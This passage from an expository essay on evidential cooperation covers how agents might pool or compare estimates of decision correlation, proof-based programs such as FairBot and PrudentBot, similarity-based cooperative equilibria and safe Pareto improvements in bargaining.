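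Σ P(e) [P(x′|x, e) − P(x′|y, e)].

Since the three probabilities of e are equal, we can replace P(e) with P(e|x) in the first term and with P(e|y) in the second. The sum is then P(x′|x) − P(x′|y), which is Carol's original influence. Evidence of this kind can direct Alice's help towards cases where Carol's influence is high, but it can't lower that influence on average. Alice's choice doesn't meet the condition whenever Carol has any influence, because influence means that Alice's choice is more likely given one of Carol's acts than given the other.

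Finnveden expects that his conclusions would need many more exceptions without this assumption. In Newcomb's problem, for example, you probably do want to know how well the predictor can predict you, which is a fact about your own influence.

Alice can also lose a deal by learning too much about her prospects. Two agents who each have an even chance of gaining power might agree that whoever gets it will help the other. Once they know who has it, that agent has nothing to gain from the agreement. Delay is also a problem because Alice's later decision may correlate with different agents than her earlier one. If she follows EDT at each step, her later self will act on the later correlations, so she should spend effort now only on evidence that bears on both the earlier and later correlations.

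### Pooling two estimates

Suppose Alice and Bob are now partners, deciding together whether to pay $1 in the hope that a distant agent, Carol, will send them $3. Alice thinks Carol is 90% likely to pay if they pay and 30% likely to if they refuse, so her d is 0.6. Bob's figures are 55% and 45%, so his d is 0.1. People who discuss ECL are in the same situation when they have different intuitions about how strongly their decisions correlate with those of distant agents.

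They could look for an act they agree on. For example, if Carol could send them more than $10 for every dollar they spent, paying would be worthwhile by both estimates. If no such act is available, they might combine their probabilities in one of several ways.

The simplest way is to average their conditional probabilities. Carol is then 72.5% likely to pay if they pay and 37.5% likely if they refuse, so d is 0.35 and they should pay, but only by a narrow margin. If they gave Alice's figures a weight of 46% instead of 50%, d would be 0.33 and they should refuse.

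Alternatively, they could average their joint distributions, the probabilities they assign to every combination of acts. For this they also need to know how likely each of them thinks they are to pay. Suppose Alice says 20% and Bob says 80%. In the combined distribution, Bob's view of what Carol does if they pay counts four times as much as Alice's, because he thinks they are four times as likely to pay. Carol's probability of paying if they pay is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.62. If they refuse, the weights are reversed, and her probability of paying is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.33. Now d is 0.29, and they should refuse.

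A third method takes the geometric mean of the two probabilities for each combination and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

| Method | Carol pays if they pay | Carol pays if they refuse | d | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Average the conditional probabilities** | 0.725 | 0.375 | 0.35 | Pay |
| **Average the joint distributions** | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.29 | Refuse |
| **The same, with 80% from Alice and 20% from Bob** | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.41 | Pay |
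| **Geometric mean** | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.40 | Pay |

The recommended act therefore depends on the method, and there are arguments for some methods over others. Averaging the joint distributions makes d depend on how likely the partners thought they were to pay, which seems wrong. If deliberation crowds out prediction, the partners don't even have such probabilities to average. With the geometric mean, d doesn't depend on these probabilities, but either partner can rule out a possibility by giving it a probability of zero. A partner who cares about the outcome could choose whichever method recommends the act he already preferred.

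Pooling requires Alice and Bob to know each other's estimates. Partners can easily share them, but two distant players of the $1/$3 game can't, and Alice could lose her influence on Bob by learning his estimate.

### Comparing the heuristics behind the estimates

A single number doesn't show how an agent arrived at it. Alice may have relied on how alike two programs look, and Bob on how often programs of a certain kind have matched. In *How disagreements about Evidential Correlations could be settled*, Soto proposes that agents compare such heuristics. They can't test the heuristics on the act they won't take, but they can test them on many other mathematical questions and see which predict better. If one set consistently predicts better, that is some reason to trust it about Carol too.

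Soto describes two ways for logical inductors to combine their traders. In the first, each agent scores its traders in its own market, and the agents then combine the best of both. This can mislead them, since a trader may have made money only because the others in its market traded badly. In the second, more thorough method, the agents put all the traders in one market from the start, average the two sets of starting weights, and supply every observation either agent has made. This takes far more computation. Soto thinks the first method may lose little if the agents have specialised in separate parts of mathematics.

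This is better than averaging two numbers, because it rewards the agent who has been right more often. But the result depends on which test questions are chosen. Suppose Alice's heuristics have an average error of 0.10 on questions about short programs and 0.20 on questions about programs that reason about one another, while Bob's have an error of 0.15 on both. If 90% of the questions concern short programs, Alice's average error is 0.11, which is lower than Bob's. If only 10% do, it is 0.19, which is higher. Alice and Bob should presumably favour questions that resemble the one about Carol, but they may disagree about which questions those are.

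Soto accepts that the method relies on the assumption that past success will generalise, and he thinks this is the best anyone can hope for. People rely on that assumption all the time. But by his own argument, two collections can do equally well on the tests and differ on everything else.

The combined heuristics could also eliminate the correlation, by letting the partners work out what Carol's program does. Even partial knowledge of the program could weaken it. If the partners become 95% sure that Carol refuses whatever they do, and keep a d of 0.6 for the remaining 5%, their overall d is 0.03. Soto sets this problem aside by assuming that Carol's program is far too complex for them to predict. He also notes a harder case, in which agents can learn a good heuristic for comparing two acts only from experience that reveals that one of the acts won't happen. Some reasoner with unusual starting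 weights would have the heuristic without that knowledge, but to find that reasoner, the agents would already have to know which heuristic they wanted.

Distant agents can't send each other their heuristics. Soto suggests that merging might still be a natural focal point, a solution that agents choose without communicating because it stands out. Each agent would then have to work out what the merged reasoner would conclude, which requires detailed knowledge of how the other thinks.

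### Why talking may not help

Soto thinks that talking may not settle Alice and Bob's disagreement, because they may also disagree about what their explanations mean. In his example, Alice says, "If you say coconut, I will Cooperate." Bob learns that Alice's program produces this sentence in this situation, but he still has to judge what the program will do if he says "coconut" and what it will do if he says "banana". Alice may see her sentence as strong evidence that she will keep her word, but Bob's heuristics may suggest otherwise. The same could happen with a more elaborate proposal, such as starting a discussion to find a mechanism they both like.

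The coconut example is weaker than it looks, because Bob loses nothing by saying a word. Unless he thinks that saying it makes Alice less likely to cooperate, he may as well say it, and then both will see what she does. The problem is more serious if Bob has to give something up. Suppose Alice promises to pay if he pays first. She thinks she is 90% likely to keep the promise, but he thinks she is only 20% likely to, and neither expects her to pay if he doesn't. Bob then expects to get back only 60 cents on average for his dollar, so he doesn't pay, and Alice never gets a chance to show that she meant what she said.

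People can trust promises without reading one another's minds. Soto attributes this to their similar brains, the shared way they learn language, and a long history of selection for getting along. Two programs from unrelated developers may have none of these. They may also have reasons not to talk, such as to protect private information. Agents who can talk may be able to use contracts, reputations or repeated dealings, and then they have less need of an evidential link.

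A reader of Soto's earlier essay suggests that the agents could instead commit to following a third program whose output neither has worked out yet. Each would have to understand only that program, not the other agent. But Alice gains from following it only if Bob does too, so she still has to judge whether he has chosen the same program.

### Programs that look for proofs

Alice and Bob may not need to estimate d if their programs can read each other's code. The simplest such program pays if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise refuses. Two copies will pay each other, and neither can pay a program that refuses. But *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that this approach is fragile. If a comment is added to one copy, the other will refuse to pay it, even though the comment doesn't change how the program runs.

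*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a more flexible program called FairBot. It searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. If its axioms prove only true statements, no other program can exploit it.

A FairBot pays only if it can prove that the other player pays, so when two FairBots meet, both paying and both refusing look consistent. If they tried to simulate each other, the simulations would never end. Barasz and colleagues instead use Löb's theorem to work out what the FairBots will do. The theorem says that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can already prove the statement itself. The argument runs as follows.

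1. Let A be the statement that Alice's FairBot pays Bob's, and B the statement that Bob's pays Alice's.
2. If A is provable, Bob's program finds the proof and pays, so B is true. In the same way, if B is provable, A is true.
3. If "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable, so "A and B" is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" is provable. Both programs find a proof, and both pay.

A program on a real computer can search only for proofs up to some length, but the argument still works if the limit is high enough. The two FairBots don't need the same code, programming language or even axioms. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) rederives the result and presents two FairBots as a Nash equilibrium between the players who choose the programs.

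FairBot's obvious weakness is that it also pays programs that would have paid it anyway. Barasz and colleagues therefore introduce PrudentBot, which pays only if it can prove that the other program pays it and can also prove, using slightly stronger axioms, that the other program doesn't pay a program that never pays. PrudentBot pays FairBots and copies of itself, but not programs that pay everyone.

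Alice still has to decide whether to use such a program. Suppose that Bob's program is a FairBot with probability f, always pays with probability u, and otherwise always refuses. These are Alice's expected payoffs in the $1/$3 game:

| Alice's program | Expected payoff | If f = 0.1 and u = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Always refuses** | 3u | $0.90 |
| **FairBot** | 2f + 2u | $0.80 |
| **PrudentBot** | 2f + 3u | $1.10 |

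Against these opponents, PrudentBot is better than always refusing if there is any chance that Bob uses a FairBot. Alice can work this out from her beliefs about which programs Bob might use, without treating her own choice of program as evidence about his. A causal decision theorist could make the same calculation, so the disagreement about d doesn't matter here.

The problem returns if Bob's program runs on heuristics. Alice may be unable to prove anything about how his program reacts to PrudentBot, and it might react badly. Soto raises this objection to the idea that agents could rewrite part of themselves to cooperate by proof. Such agents have to estimate how others would respond to the rewrite and how the new part would interact with their remaining heuristics. There is a fact about how Bob's program responds to any given code, but Alice may have to choose before she can work it out.

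The method also depends on the programs being able to read each other. In another of Finnveden's cases, Alice and Bob each choose a successor to play a game in which each player can pay $1 to give the other $10. Neither successor can see anything about the other. Alice can send one that always refuses, or a cooperative one that expects its choice to match its counterpart's. She thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob sends the cooperative kind. Her cooperative successor would calculate that paying is worth 0.5 × $10 − $1 = $4, and would pay. But if Alice's choice of successor gives her no evidence about Bob's, she does better to send the one that refuses. Finnveden notes that the cooperative successor would be a much better choice if each side could see what the other had sent. Agents in distant parts of the universe can't see each other's code, so for them adopting a cooperative program is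 another act whose value depends on d.

### A shared similarity score

Full access to another program's code is rare, and much code is too long to analyse anyway. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), by Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues, considers agents who see only a single number measuring how different they are. Two principals (the people or agents in charge) each submit a policy, which receives the number and then acts. The number might come from a trusted mediator, or the agents might see that the same code base produced them both.

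One of the paper's examples is the $1/$3 game with a dollar added to every payoff. Each player's policy has a threshold. Each player receives a reported difference, which is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. A player pays if their reported difference is no higher than their threshold. If Alice's threshold is 0.5 and Bob's is 0.75, the gap is 0.25, so she pays 25% of the time and he pays 50% of the time.

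If both thresholds are 1, both always pay. The table shows what happens if Bob keeps his at 1 and Alice lowers hers to save money.

| Alice's threshold | Alice pays | Bob pays | Alice's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 100% | 100% | $2.00 |
| **0.9** | 80% | 90% | $1.90 |
| **0.75** | 50% | 75% | $1.75 |
| **0.5** | 0% | 50% | $1.50 |

If Alice lowers her threshold, her policy becomes less like Bob's, so his pays less often. His chance of paying falls half as fast as hers, and she loses overall because a half is more than a third. This ratio plays the same role as d did before, but it follows from how the score works, so Alice and Bob can both calculate it and have no reason to disagree. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that the principals face an ordinary strategic problem, which avoids the philosophical question of whether an agent should treat her own choice as evidence.

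The principals still have to choose the score, and their choice affects which outcomes are equilibria. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that an outcome is an equilibrium under some score if each player gets more than the other could limit her to. For example, a score could make it an equilibrium for Alice to always pay and Bob to pay half the time, which gives her 50 cents and him $2.50. The score would only have to be "similar" for one particular pair of policies and "different" whenever a player departs from it.

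More natural scores lead to fairer outcomes. Suppose a score treats the players symmetrically and gives copies the lowest difference, and suppose a policy can always make itself look about as different as possible, whatever else it does. In symmetric games like this one, the best equilibrium then gives both players the same payoff. But the principals may not reach it. In the threshold example, any shared threshold from 0 to 1 is an equilibrium. If both choose 0.3, they pay 30% of the time and expect 60 cents each. It is also an equilibrium for neither to ever pay.

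Oesterheld and colleagues also trained neural networks on a more complicated prisoner's dilemma, in which full cooperation gives each player −1 and full defection gives −5. In 26 runs, two randomly initialised networks took turns learning the best response to each other, and in all of them the networks ended up generally defecting. In another 28 runs, the networks first learned to do well against both copies of themselves and random opponents. In 26 of these, they reached a partly cooperative equilibrium, and the average payoff was about −2.8. So networks can learn to use a similarity score, but in these experiments they needed this initial training to do so.

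The score in the experiments was the average distance between the two networks' outputs over a chosen range of inputs, plus noise. A different range could give a different score, and Alice had the same difficulty when she tried to measure how similar two algorithms are. With a shared score, both sides use the same measure, even if it isn't the uniquely correct one. But they need a way to agree on the measure and receive the score. Alice could invent a score for herself and a distant stranger, but his policy would respond to the number he had invented, if he had one at all.

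### Safe Pareto improvements

The agenda that the Center on Long-Term Risk published in April 2026 instead aims to limit the damage when agents fail to agree, using safe Pareto improvements. These are changes in how agents bargain that leave all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. Suppose one AI system demands 50% of something and another demands 80%, and the second would set off a doomsday device if the first refused. Without agreeing on what division would be fair, they could keep their demands and agree in advance that neither will use such a device if bargaining fails.

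DiGiovanni and colleagues (2024) prove one version of this in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*. The players submit programs that can read each other's code and renegotiate a bad outcome. Under certain conditions on the players' beliefs, each player prefers to renegotiate and is sure to get at least as much as she would in the efficient outcome that is worst for her. An outcome is efficient if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse.

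This guarantee is valuable when the alternative is a war, but it doesn't help Alice in the $1/$3 game. One efficient outcome there is that she pays and Bob refuses, which costs her $1, so the guarantee only limits her loss to $1. She can already avoid any loss by refusing. The paper also proves that renegotiation can't guarantee a better bound.

The agenda does bear on Soto's argument in one respect. In the framework of DiGiovanni and colleagues, agents must be able to verify exactly how another's commitment would have responded to different commitments. Otherwise, Alice might worry that Bob is bargaining harder because he knows she will soften the consequences. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to study whether surrogate goals could avoid this requirement. An agent with a surrogate goal gives its successor something new to care about, so that others threaten that instead of what the agent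 originally valued. Bob might then need to check only that Alice had changed her successor's goals and handed it the bargaining, not how it would have behaved in cases that never arise.

This is still an open research question. If the approach works, agents could avoid some disagreements about untested conditionals, but they would still have to inspect each other's goals, which distant strangers can't do. The agenda includes no method for deciding whether Alice's 0.5 or Bob's 0.1 is the better estimate.
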